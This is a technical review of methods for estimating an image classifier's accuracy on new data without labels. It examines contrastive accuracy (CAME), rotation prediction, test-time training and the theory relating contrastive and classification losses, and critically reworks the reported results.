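Suppose that a batch contains photographs of a horse, a dog, a cat and a truck. The table shows invented similarities between the first copy of each image (rows) and the second copies (columns):

| | Horse 2 | Dog 2 | Cat 2 | Truck 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dog 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cat 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Truck 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

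The network picks the highest number in each row. It matches the horse, the cat and the truck correctly, but it pairs the first copy of the dog with the second copy of the cat. Contrastive accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%. In the formula that Peng and colleagues give, it is

a_con = (number of images whose second copy is the most similar of the N candidates) / N.

Searching down the columns instead gives an accuracy of 100%, because every second copy finds its correct partner. The documentation for the software library nidl defines contrastive accuracy as the average of the accuracies in the two directions, which would be 87.5% here.

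The loss also depends on how far each match's similarity is from those of the other candidates. If we count only the four second copies as candidates and set the temperature to 0.07, the horse's match gets a probability of 0.996 and a loss of 0.004. The dog's match gets a probability of 0.19 and a loss of 1.65, even though its similarity is only 0.1 below the cat's.

### Why the score depends on the rest of the batch

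If the same four images are split into two batches, with the horse and dog in one and the cat and truck in the other, the dog is no longer compared with the cat. Its best match is now the correct one, and contrastive accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, although the network and the images have not changed.

We can work out the size of this effect. For a given copy, let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen other image looks more similar to it than its true match does. The network is right only if none of the *N* − 1 other images does so. If those images are independent draws from the test set, the probability of a correct match is

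(1 − q)^(N−1).

The table gives this probability in per cent:

| q | N = 32 | N = 128 | N = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 81.5 |
| 0.001 | 96.9 | 88.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.01 | 73.2 | 27.9 | 0.0 |

In a real test set, *q* varies from image to image, so the average score falls more slowly as the batch grows than it does in any single row. The score expected from guessing, 1/*N*, also falls, from 3.1% at 32 images to 0.05% at 2,048.

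The rows show how similarity among the test images affects contrastive accuracy. If a camera films one empty road for an hour, nearly all the frames look alike, so *q* is high and contrastive accuracy is low, even though the classifier could still label every frame correctly. A varied collection has a low *q*, so the network can match copies easily whether or not it can classify the images correctly. The order of the files also matters, because sorting a test set by class puts the most similar images in the same batch. Rotation accuracy has none of these problems, because the network predicts each rotation from a single image.

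A user of CAME therefore has to use the same batch size when fitting the line and when applying it, and should shuffle the images. Peng and colleagues report the batch size for training (2,048 images for MNIST and 128 for the other datasets) but not for scoring.

### From matches to an accuracy estimate

The remaining steps follow the rotation method. Peng and colleagues fitted each line to 400 synthetic test sets, then applied the lines to nine test sets or groups of sets. The figures are in per cent, and the last column is the estimate minus the truth:

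| Test set | Contrastive accuracy | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.19 | 23.94 | 23.42 | +0.52 |
| USPS | 42.98 | 88.40 | 88.64 | −0.24 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.47 | 80.31 | 80.80 | −0.49 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 80.60 | 74.55 | 73.71 | +0.84 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 98.74 | 45.70 | 48.04 | −2.34 |
| Caltech | 98.43 | 96.88 | 96.08 | +0.80 |
| Pascal | 91.74 | 85.89 | 85.04 | +0.85 |
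| ImageNet | 90.02 | 83.47 | 82.66 | +0.81 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 82.83 | 42.51 | 40.41 | +2.10 |

The three rows ending in "C" are averages over 95 corrupted sets each.

The relationship between contrastive and classification accuracy differs greatly between networks. A contrastive accuracy of about 98.5% corresponds to a classification accuracy of 96% on Caltech and 48% on CIFAR-100-C. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, the average contrastive accuracy is so close to 100% that most of the 95 sets must lie within a few points of one another. A tiny change in contrastive accuracy must then correspond to a large change in classification accuracy.

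Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet share one network, so one line should relate contrastive accuracy to estimated accuracy for all three, and we can recover it from two of them. From Pascal to Caltech, contrastive accuracy rises by 6.69 points and the estimate by 10.99, so the slope is 10.99 / 6.69 = 1.643. The intercept is 85.89 − 1.643 × 91.74, or about −64.8. For ImageNet, the line gives 1.643 × 90.02 − 64.8, or about 83.1%, compared with the reported estimate of 83.5%.

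The gap of 0.4 points is small, about half the size of the errors reported for these three collections, but too large for rounding to explain. One possible cause is that the copies are random, so two scoring runs would give slightly different results. Another is that Peng and colleagues describe fitting the line to "soft" scores, meaning the probabilities the network gives to the right answers, although their formulas count correct answers.

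### Comparing the errors with other methods

Peng and colleagues report that CAME reduced the estimation error by about 47% on average compared with the best earlier method. The table gives some of the errors they list, in percentage points. The column for distance and feature statistics refers to Deng and Zheng's neural network, and the ATC column to the version of average thresholded confidence that uses entropy:

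| Test set | CAME | Rotation | Distance and feature statistics | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 0.24 | 12.42 | 0.03 | not given |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.49 | 3.74 | 0.83 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 2.34 | not given | not given | 4.72 |
| ImageNet | 0.81 | 3.15 | 2.99 | not given |
| TinyImageNet-C | 2.50 | 8.21 | 7.96 | 5.00 |

CAME has the lowest error in four of the five rows, but the columns do not all come from the same experiment. Many of the figures for older methods come from other teams' papers, which tested the estimators on different classifiers. For instance, the rotation figure for TinyImageNet-C matches one in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2021). That paper used 75 corrupted sets, while CAME used 95. It also reported root mean squared error, which is never smaller than the mean absolute error CAME reports, for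 the same predictions.

The errors on the corrupted sets may also be larger than reported. The reported mean absolute errors, 0.84 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.34 on CIFAR-100-C, exactly match the differences between the average estimate and the average true accuracy. A true mean absolute error would match that difference only if the line's estimates were all too high or all too low across the 95 sets. Overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out, in which case the error on a single set could be much larger. The TinyImageNet-C figure does not have this problem, since its mean absolute error of 2.50 points is larger than the 2.10-point difference between the averages.

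Better correlation doesn't explain CAME's small errors. On the synthetic CIFAR-10 sets, its Pearson and Spearman correlations are both about 0.955, slightly below the 0.981 that Deng and colleagues found for rotation with the same network design. On CIFAR-100, CAME is higher, at about 0.96 compared with 0.950 for rotation.

For the network trained on COCO, the two correlations are 0.898 and 0.962, and the paper is inconsistent about which one is Pearson's *r*. Even if it is the higher one, a typical synthetic set misses the line by 0.27 times the standard deviation of the accuracies. The errors on the three real collections are all about 0.8 points. The synthetic sets would fit the line that well only if their accuracies had a standard deviation of just 3 points, which is implausible because 60 of the sets contain corruptions such as blur and noise. The real photographs therefore seem to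 fit the line better than the altered images used to draw it. With only three collections this could be luck, but it is a reason not to expect errors below 1 point elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues ran a harder test, on which CAME has not been evaluated. They collected 20 sets of photographs from Flickr, one for each year from 2001 to 2020, using the CIFAR-10 classes as search terms. For a ResNet-44, the nine estimators they compared had errors of 7.0 to 8.8 points on these photographs, but only 1.3 to 2.0 points on synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10.1. Rotation's error was 8.5 points on the photographs and 2.0 on the corruptions.

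### How much the settings matter

Peng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with other networks, random seeds and loss weights. In the table, each row changes one thing from the standard setup, a DenseNet-40-12 with seed 0 and a contrastive weight of 0.001. The last column is the error on CIFAR-10.1, in percentage points:

| Setup | r on synthetic sets | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.957 | 0.49 |
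| Seed 21 | 0.892 | 0.65 |
| Seed 42 | 0.869 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.853 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.854 | 0.63 |
| VGG-11 | 0.816 | 1.17 |
| VGG-19 | 0.863 | 0.77 |
| Weight 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.91 |
| Weight 0.1 | 0.946 | 2.87 |
| Weight 1 | 0.953 | 0.71 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that CAME is robust to the choice of network and random seed. This is mostly fair for the errors, since the largest, 1.17 points for VGG-11, is well below the 3.74 points that Deng and colleagues reported for rotation. The correlations are much less stable. Changing only the random seed lowered *r* from 0.957 to 0.869, and the standard setup uses the best of the three seeds. The four other networks have correlations below 0.87, whereas Deng and colleagues found at least 0.975 for rotation with five networks on CIFAR-10.

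Peng and colleagues say that CAME is more likely to perform well with a contrastive weight below 0.01, but neither its error nor its correlation follows a clear pattern as the weight changes. The error is 0.49 at a weight of 0.001, 0.91 at 0.01, 2.87 at 0.1, and 0.71 at 1. The correlation dips at 0.01 and recovers at 0.1, where the error is highest. With a single run at each weight and such large differences between seeds, some of this variation is probably due to chance.

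The test set is also too small to reliably distinguish an error of 0.49 points from one of 0.92. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so an accuracy of 81% measured on it has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

Peng and colleagues judged each variation in the settings partly by its error on CIFAR-10.1, which can be computed only with the labels that the method is supposed to do without. For the image alterations and the temperature, the best values in their tests were also the defaults, which someone could have adopted without seeing any test results. The loss weight had no such default. In the paper's comparison of weights, 0.001 and 1 gave the same correlations on the synthetic sets to three decimal places, so those correlations could not have been used to choose between them. The error on the labelled test set could have been used, and the headline figure of 0.49 comes from the weight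 with the lowest error.

The paper does not say whether that error decided the choice, and the difference between 0.49 and 0.71 would hardly matter in practice. But a user who picked 0.1 would have lost most of the advantage over rotation, and could not have predicted this from the correlation of 0.946.

### Whether joint training costs accuracy

Like Deng and colleagues, Peng and colleagues require that the auxiliary task should not make the classifier worse. They argue that CAME meets this condition by comparing its classifiers with those of Deng and Zheng, which had no auxiliary task. The accuracies are in per cent:

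| Test set | Classification only | With contrastive task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46 | 23.42 | −2.04 |
| USPS | 64.08 | 88.64 | +24.56 |
| Pascal | 86.13 | 85.04 | −1.09 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 96.08 | +2.68 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 82.66 | −6.17 |

These figures don't support the claim that joint training doesn't reduce classification accuracy. On ImageNet, the jointly trained classifier makes 17.3 errors per hundred images instead of 11.2. On USPS, its accuracy is almost 25 points higher, a difference so large that other parts of the training probably contributed. A different team trained the classification-only networks, although Peng and colleagues call the comparison like for like. A fair test would be to train the same network with and without the contrastive task and change nothing else, as Deng and colleagues did for rotation.

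Results on CIFAR-10.1 give another reason for doubt. CAME's contrastive DenseNet-40-12 classifies 80.80% of the images correctly, while the one Deng and colleagues trained with rotation classifies 88.15% correctly, so the contrastive network makes about 60% more mistakes. Differences in training could account for some or all of the gap, and neither study isolated the cause.

One possible explanation is the heavy recolouring that contrastive learning needs. In ImageNet experiments, Chen and colleagues found that stronger colour changes improved SimCLR's features but slightly reduced a supervised network's accuracy, from 77.0% with the weakest changes to 75.7% with the standard ones. That 1.3-point loss is much smaller than the 7-point gap on CIFAR-10.1, so recolouring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

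CAME's estimate for CIFAR-10.1 was about 3 points closer to the true accuracy than the rotation estimate, but few people would accept a classifier that is 7 points less accurate to get a closer estimate.

Peng and colleagues also tried training the backbone on the contrastive task first and then adapting it to classification. On CIFAR-10.1, this network had a higher contrastive accuracy than the jointly trained one (94.87% against 88.47%) but a far lower classification accuracy, at 61.20%. The line fitted for this network gave an estimate of 60.20%, and the jointly trained network's own line also worked.

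### Work since 2023

Few researchers appear to have developed contrastive accuracy further as an estimator, and CAME's own group soon moved away from auxiliary tasks. In *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) list a separate self-supervised training objective among the drawbacks they want to avoid. Their estimator uses only the classifier's outputs before softmax. It computes an energy for each image, which tends to be low when the classifier strongly favours one class. It then combines the energies of the whole test set into one statistic and converts that to an accuracy estimate with a line fitted on synthetic sets.

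This method's accuracy estimates were off by 0.86 points on CIFAR-10.1, averaged over three networks. That is close to CAME's 0.49, though the study does not include CAME among its baselines. The method works on a finished classifier without retraining. Its error rose to 4.78 points on STL-10, which differs more from CIFAR-10.

Recent comparisons mostly leave out auxiliary tasks. *ALSA* (2025) reports average errors on CIFAR-10.1 between 1.22 and 5.70 points for seven estimators, none of them based on a self-supervised task. ATC's error there was 1.27 points, less than half the figure in CAME's table. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) groups earlier signals into confidence, agreement between predictions, and shifts in the distribution of predictions. It objects that all of these come from the model under test, whose predictions become biased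 when the data shift, and adds guidance from a large general-purpose model. The same objection applies to contrastive accuracy, which depends on the backbone it is supposed to check.

The most closely related recent paper is *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025), which estimates how well a network will do on its main task from the self-supervised task used to train it. One experiment used labelled product photographs from Amazon and unlabelled pictures of the same kinds of object from two cameras. The correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.674. The method needed 155 labelled examples and 1,550 unlabelled ones.

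## Why the two error rates move together

Across synthetic test sets, rotation accuracy and contrastive accuracy both rose and fell with classification accuracy. Whether they will also do so at a new site depends on why they are linked. One explanation is that a shift damages features that the auxiliary task and classification both use. Another is that changes to the shared weights that help one task tend to help the other. For contrastive learning, there is also a mathematical argument based on an inequality between the contrastive loss and the classification loss.

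### Damage to shared features

A toy model makes the first explanation exact, although it is only an illustration and leaves out almost everything about a real network.

Suppose that the main task has two equally common classes and the auxiliary task has two equally common answers. Each head reads one number from the backbone. For the main task, that number is +*m* for one class and −*m* for the other, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the head picks a class by the number's sign. The auxiliary task works in the same way with its own value of *m*, the strength of its feature. A shift of severity *s* adds independent noise of variance *s*² to both numbers, so the total variance becomes 1 + *s*². A head is right when the noise does not outweigh the signal, which happens with probability

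accuracy = Φ(m / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With a strength of 2 for the main task and 1.5 for the auxiliary task, the accuracies in per cent are:

| Severity s | Main task | Auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 68.6 | 64.2 |

The accuracies fall together because both depend on *s*. If we apply the inverse of Φ to each accuracy, we get 2/√(1 + *s*²) for the main task and 1.5/√(1 + *s*²) for the auxiliary task. The first is always 4/3 of the second, so the relationship is exactly linear after this transformation.

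The relation between the raw accuracies is only roughly linear. For each point of auxiliary accuracy lost, main accuracy falls by 0.72 points between severities 0 and 1, 1.00 between 1 and 2, and 1.20 between 2 and 4. Pearson's *r* over the first three rows is still 0.996, so the relation can bend even when the correlation is close to 1. A line drawn through the first two rows predicts a main accuracy of 84.4% at severity 2, which is 3 points too high, and 76.8% at severity 4, which is 8 points too high. Deng and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both fitted their lines to raw accuracies. If real networks behave at all like the toy model, a line fitted on mild alterations will overestimate accuracy on severe ones.

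The model also assumes that the shift adds noise. The relationship between the two accuracies can change under other types of shift, even when they affect both features identically. Suppose the shift instead raises both features by 2, as a change in lighting might. The main task's accuracy is then 75.0%, because one class is almost always classified correctly and the other is classified correctly half the time. The auxiliary accuracy is 65.4%, which the 4/3 rule would convert into an estimate of 70.2% for the main task. If the shift affected only the main task's feature, the auxiliary accuracy would not change.

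In the toy model, the noise in one number is independent of the noise in the other. Within a single test set, an image with an auxiliary error is therefore no more likely than any other to be misclassified. The two error rates are correlated only across whole test sets, so a user cannot use even a high correlation to identify which images the classifier got wrong.

In real networks, the two kinds of error also seem to be somewhat linked on individual images. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report that roughly 20% of their test images had a rotation loss above a chosen threshold, and that these included most of the misclassified images. They mention this only as a possible way to save computing time and give no exact counts. It is still more direct evidence for shared damage than a correlation between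 test sets, which could arise simply because both error rates rise with the severity of the shift.

### Which layers a shift disturbs

If shared damage is the explanation, shifts should disturb the layers that both tasks use. Cohen, Shulman and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness*, looked for the layers most sensitive to corruption. They trained a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10, then retrained one block of layers at a time on corrupted images while holding the rest fixed. If a block's features changed a lot, the corruption had presumably disturbed that block. As a baseline, they measured how much the same block differs between networks trained from different random starts.

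The early blocks changed the most relative to that baseline. In the rotation and contrastive methods, both heads depend on these early layers, so the result fits the explanation. But the networks were trained only to classify, and the shifts were artificial corruptions. The experiment shows where the damage occurs, but it did not measure how closely rotation errors follow that damage.

Sharing all the early layers between the two tasks may not produce the best classifier. Cohen and colleagues built a network with separate early layers for each task, in which the main task's filters are weighted combinations of the rotation task's filters. It misclassified 14.6% of CIFAR-10.1, compared with 16.7% for a network whose tasks shared those layers. If rotation accuracy is informative because the shift damages features that both tasks use, then a design that shares less could improve the classifier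 but make its accuracy harder to estimate.

### Training on the test image

Sun and colleagues used rotation prediction to improve a classifier on new data, not to estimate its accuracy. They first train a network on classification and rotation together. In their ResNet-26, the two tasks share the first two of three groups of layers. For each test image, they make randomly cropped and mirrored copies, rotate them, and take ten small training steps to reduce the rotation loss, which changes the shared layers. They then classify the image and restore the original weights before the next one. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

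On CIFAR-10.1, an ordinary network misclassified 17.4% of images. A jointly trained network misclassified 16.7%, and adding test-time training lowered its error to 15.9%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, test-time training beat joint training alone for every type of corruption. The test-time training steps use no class labels, so reducing the rotation loss must somehow reduce classification errors.

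Sun and colleagues explain this with gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Let g_m be the gradient of the main loss for one image and g_s the gradient of the self-supervised loss, both with respect to the shared weights. Their inner product, ⟨g_m, g_s⟩, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. A training step of size η against g_s changes the main loss by about −η⟨g_m, g_s⟩, so when the inner product is positive, the step lowers the main loss as well as the self-supervised loss.

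Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes that neither gradient is longer than *G* and that the main loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and β-smooth, which means that moving the weights by some distance changes its gradient by at most β times that distance. If ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ is greater than a positive number ε, one step of size η = ε/(βG²) is certain to lower the main loss.

The proof starts from a standard inequality for smooth functions:

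new main loss ≤ old main loss − η⟨g_m, g_s⟩ + ½βη²‖g_s‖².

The second term on the right is the benefit of moving in a helpful direction, and the third is the most that curvature can offset. With the chosen step size, the benefit is more than ε²/(βG²) and the curvature term is at most ε²/(2βG²), so the main loss falls by more than ε²/(2βG²). For example, if ε = 0.5, β = 2 and G = 1, the step size is 0.25 and the loss falls by more than 0.0625.

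Sun and colleagues use convexity in their proof, but this shorter argument does not need it. This helps because a deep network's loss is not convex. The argument does require the gradients to align, which is hard to guarantee.

To see whether alignment matters in practice, Sun and colleagues computed the average inner product for each of the 75 test sets in CIFAR-10-C and compared it with how much test-time training improved the error rate. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard method and 0.89 for the online version.

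These correlations are strong, but an inner product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. Severe corruption probably makes both losses larger and their gradients longer, and it also leaves more errors for adaptation to fix. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the severity of the corruption rather than the angle between the gradients.

### Improving a classifier is not the same as estimating its accuracy

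The 0.93 does not support using rotation accuracy as a proxy, because it relates gradient alignment to an *improvement* in classification. An estimator needs a relationship between the *levels* of the two accuracies. The inner product can't serve as an estimator on unlabelled data either, because computing g_m requires the correct class of each image.

A linear example from the same paper shows how far apart the two questions are. In it, a network predicts one number for each task from an input *x*. Let e_m and e_s be the errors, meaning the correct value minus the prediction, and let **v** and **w** be the weights of the two heads. Each loss is half the squared error, and the inner product of the gradients is

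⟨g_m, g_s⟩ = e_m × e_s × (**v** · **w**) × ‖x‖².

Suppose that **v** · **w** is positive, so the heads use the features in similar ways, and that e_s equals −e_m on every test set in a series. The two losses are then always equal, so the auxiliary loss is a perfect proxy for the main loss. But the inner product is always negative, and training on the auxiliary task would make the main predictions worse.

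On another series of test sets, suppose e_s stays at 2 while e_m ranges from 0.1 to 3. The gradients are aligned on every set, so small steps on the auxiliary task always help the main task. But the auxiliary loss is always 2 while the main loss ranges from 0.005 to 4.5, so a user could not infer the main loss from the auxiliary loss. Gradient alignment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good proxy.

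The success of test-time training shows that the two tasks depend on some of the same features under shift, which is weak evidence for the proxy. When Sun and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on video frames, test-time training raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, compared with joint training alone, but accuracy for aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Most of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and aeroplanes are hard to orient without such a clue.

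Cohen and colleagues found no benefit from test-time training when they trained on SVHN's house numbers and tested on MNIST. Joint training on rotation prediction reduced the error from 41.9% to 29.6%, but reducing the rotation loss on the test images as well left it at 29.7%. They suspect that the shift was so large that the extra training steps overfitted to each image.

Anyone using both methods should measure rotation accuracy before adapting the network. Adaptation trains the network to predict rotation on the same images that the user wants to score, so its rotation accuracy afterwards is likely to be too high. The line fitted to the original network would also no longer apply.

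### Rotation in multimodal language models

*Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends test-time training to models that answer questions about images. The model receives a test image and a copy rotated by up to 45 degrees, and must state the rotation's direction, its size (small, medium or large) and its exact angle. It trains on this task for eight steps, updating only a small set of added weights, and then answers the original question.

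Four models from the Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT families all improved on each of five benchmarks. Most of the gains were small. On the four benchmarks scored out of 100, they ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 points. The largest of these was on MMVet, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B went from 42.6 to 44.6. MMVet has only 218 questions, so two points correspond to about four questions.

The study does not show whether a model that is good at rotation on some set of images is also good at the main task there. It reports neither rotation accuracy nor how it correlates with accuracy on the main task. The closest evidence is two plots, each for one test question, of how the loss changes as the weights move. After rotation training, the plots look similar to those of a model trained on the correct answer. Two examples cannot establish a general relationship, and the plots concern training rather than estimating accuracy.

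Rotation accuracy from this setup might also be a poor proxy. The model receives the original next to the rotated copy, so it can work out the angle by comparing lines and edges, without having learned which way up a horse should be. The network in Deng and colleagues' method has no original to compare with.

### The inequality behind contrastive accuracy

Peng and colleagues present a theorem as the theoretical basis for CAME. In slightly simplified notation, it is

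L_NCE(f*) − O(1/√M) ≤ L_mean(f*) + log(M/K) ≤ L_NCE(f*) + O(1/√M).

Here L_NCE is the contrastive loss, *K* is the number of classes, and *M* is the number of negatives, the copies of other images that the network has to tell apart from the correct match. The network f* minimizes the contrastive loss. O(1/√M) is an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and log(M/K) corrects for one loss comparing *M* candidates and the other *K*.

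L_mean is the cross-entropy loss of the mean classifier. This classifier uses the average features of each class as that class's weights, so it favours the class whose average is most similar to the image's features. If the error term is small, the inequality lets us calculate L_mean almost exactly from the contrastive loss. Peng and colleagues conclude that the relationship holds "in any unseen test data distribution", and that contrastive accuracy can therefore predict classification accuracy on new data.

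The theorem comes from *Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which contains no such claim about unseen distributions. The theorem concerns networks that learn features by contrastive training alone, and it explains how matching copies of single images can separate whole classes.

The explanation relies on overlap between altered copies of different images. For example, tight crops from photographs of two different cars may both show only a wheel. A network that gives every copy of an image the same features must then give both photographs the same features, because they share a copy. Wang and colleagues draw a graph in which each image is a point and a line joins any two images that can produce the same copy. If a chain of lines connects every pair of images in a class, such a network gives all of them the same features.

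The proof needs several assumptions:

- Altering an image never changes its class.
- Within each class, the graph is connected.
- At the lowest contrastive loss, all copies of an image have exactly the same features.

Without the assumption about the graph, the theorem can fail. Wang and colleagues describe a network that gives all altered copies of an image the same features but scatters the features of different images at random, regardless of class. If the alterations are so weak that no two images can produce the same altered copy, this network reaches the minimum contrastive loss, but its classification accuracy is close to chance.

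Their CIFAR-10 experiments show a similar pattern. Classification accuracy after contrastive training was 25% with very weak cropping and 75% with moderate cropping. It fell to 29% with extreme cropping, because copies from different classes had begun to overlap. Even at the moderate setting, 3.6% of the lines in the graph joined images of different classes. Wang and colleagues accept that their assumptions hold only approximately for real images.

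### How much the inequality guarantees

Small departures from the assumptions weaken the guarantee a lot. In an extended version of the theory, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, give explicit sizes for the error terms. If all copies of an image have identical features, the margin on each side of the inequality is

4√α + e/√M,

where α is the probability that two copies of an image belong to different classes and *e* is about 2.718.

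To judge that margin, we need to know how much L_mean can vary. With ten equally common classes and features of length 1, L_mean is 2.303 for a network that cannot distinguish the classes and 1.377 for one that separates them perfectly, a range of 0.926.

CAME's CIFAR-10 network trained with 128 images per batch, which gives 254 negatives. Even if α is zero, the margin is 0.17 on each side, so the guaranteed interval covers more than a third of the range. If 1% of pairs have mismatched classes, the margin grows to 0.57 and the interval becomes wider than the range. The true gap between the losses may be far smaller than these worst-case figures, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments rather than the theorem.

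Another problem is that CAME's network is not the f* of the theorem. It trained mostly on classification, so there is no reason to expect the lowest possible contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues do have a more general result for any network. It needs only the assumption that alterations preserve the class, but it adds terms that depend on *V*, the average squared distance between an image's features and the average for its class:

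L_NCE − √V − V/2 − O(1/√M) ≤ L_mean + log(M/K) ≤ L_NCE + √V + O(1/√M).

This version can also apply to shifted data if the classes remain equally common. But with a *V* of only 0.25, the extra terms alone make the interval 1.125 wide, again more than the full range of 0.926. Measuring *V* at a new site would also require knowing the class of each image.

Peng and colleagues recognise that they need *V* to be negligible under shift. As evidence that it is, they give a two-dimensional plot of the network's features on CIFAR-10.1, in which the classes form clusters, and the contrastive accuracy of 88.47% on the same images. This is weak evidence for a claim about unseen distributions in general, because it comes from a single, mildly shifted test set.

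The contrastive accuracy is evidence against the strict form of the assumptions. If *V* were zero, all images of a class would have identical features, and the network could not distinguish an image's own copy from copies of other images in the class. In a batch of 128 images from ten classes, it would have to guess among about 13 candidates, for a contrastive accuracy of about 8%. The measured 88.47% means that the network distinguishes images within a class. Those differences might be tiny, so *V* could still be small, but a high contrastive accuracy does not show that it is.

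The theorem relates two losses, whereas CAME fits a line to two accuracies. In the theorem's ideal case, a classifier could be perfect while contrastive accuracy was close to its minimum. The inequality therefore does not imply the positive correlation between accuracies that CAME relies on.

### What changes when the data shift

Even if L_mean were known exactly at a new site, it would describe a different classifier from the one CAME uses. The mean classifier gets its weights from the average features of each class, and the inequality holds on shifted data only if those averages are computed from that data. CAME's classification head instead keeps the weights it learned in training.

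As an extreme example, suppose that a shift reverses the sign of every feature. The similarity between two images is the dot product of their features, which doesn't change when both reverse sign, so the contrastive loss and contrastive accuracy stay the same. The class averages reverse too, so the mean classifier remains as accurate as before. But a head with fixed weights and no constant terms now gives its lowest score to the class that used to get its highest, and nearly all its answers are wrong. The inequality would still hold, so it couldn't be used to detect the failure. Real shifts are less uniform than this, and CAME's extra projection head might respond to such a reversal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

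In *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, Alvandi and Rezaei (2025) also object that earlier theory assumes the data stay the same between contrastive training and classification. Their bound adds a penalty that grows at most in proportion to the distance each class average moves. If the averages do not move, the penalty is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier result.

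This deals with part of the problem but does not justify CAME's procedure. The new bound uses the contrastive loss on the original training data, whereas CAME measures contrastive accuracy on the new data. The penalty depends on the new class averages, which a user cannot compute without labels. In the proof, the images to be classified still come from the original distribution, and only the class averages come from the new one.

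## How rotation prediction compares with other estimators across kinds of shift

Theory can't guarantee that rotation accuracy will track classification accuracy on new data, so the case for using it depends on experiments with many kinds of shift. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) compared rotation with ten other existing estimators and the paper's own new estimator, MaNo. Rotation was one of the weaker methods on corrupted images, one of the best on two collections that mix photographs with artwork, and the worst on microscope images of cells.

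### The design of the tests

Xie and colleagues used the related networks ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2, a wider version of ResNet50. Each estimator scored every test set, and R² measured how closely a straight line fitted the scores to the true accuracies. Xie and colleagues trained the rotation head during the network's original training, so these tests are closer to Deng and colleagues' design than those that added a head to a finished classifier.

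The same team's *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses the same three networks and introduces another estimator, GdScore. Its rotation figures are identical to MaNo's on every benchmark the two papers share, so the two sets of figures count as one piece of evidence. The GdScore paper adds two benchmarks, Office-31 and Camelyon17.

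Both new estimators work on an already trained classifier. MaNo rescales the outputs for each image so that they add up to 1, raises each number to the fourth power, averages over all images and classes, and takes the fourth root. With ten classes, the result is 0.1 if the network always spreads its probability evenly and 0.56 if it always puts all of it on one class. GdScore measures how much one training step on the test images would change the network's last layer. As labels for that step, it uses the network's predictions where confidence is above 0.5 and random classes elsewhere.

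### Corrupted images

The table gives R² averaged over the three networks. COT, or confidence optimal transport, measures how far the predicted classes are from the known mix of classes at the training site. The last column is rotation's place among all 12 estimators:

| Benchmark | Rotation | Average confidence | ATC | Fréchet distance | COT | MaNo | Rotation's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
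| CIFAR-10 | 0.840 | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.874 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.863 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 11 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.712 | 0.845 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 8 |
| Entity-13 | 0.933 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.946 | 0.992 | 5 |
| Entity-30 | 0.955 | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.870 | 0.958 | 0.989 | 4 |
| Living-17 | 0.897 | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 8 |
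| Nonliving-26 | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 5 |

These averages are calculated from the values for individual networks, because some of the printed averages are wrong. For Living-17, Xie and colleagues print an average of 0.933 for rotation, the same as for Entity-13, but the values for the three networks average 0.897. The printed average would rank rotation fifth instead of eighth. The TinyImageNet rows also look unreliable. ResNet18 and ResNet50 have the same R² to three decimal places for five of the 12 estimators, including rotation, so one row may be partly copied from the other.

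On CIFAR-10, if the true accuracies again have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between 0.840 and 0.996 means that the line fitted to rotation accuracy typically misses the true accuracy by about 6 points, while the line fitted to MaNo misses by about 1.

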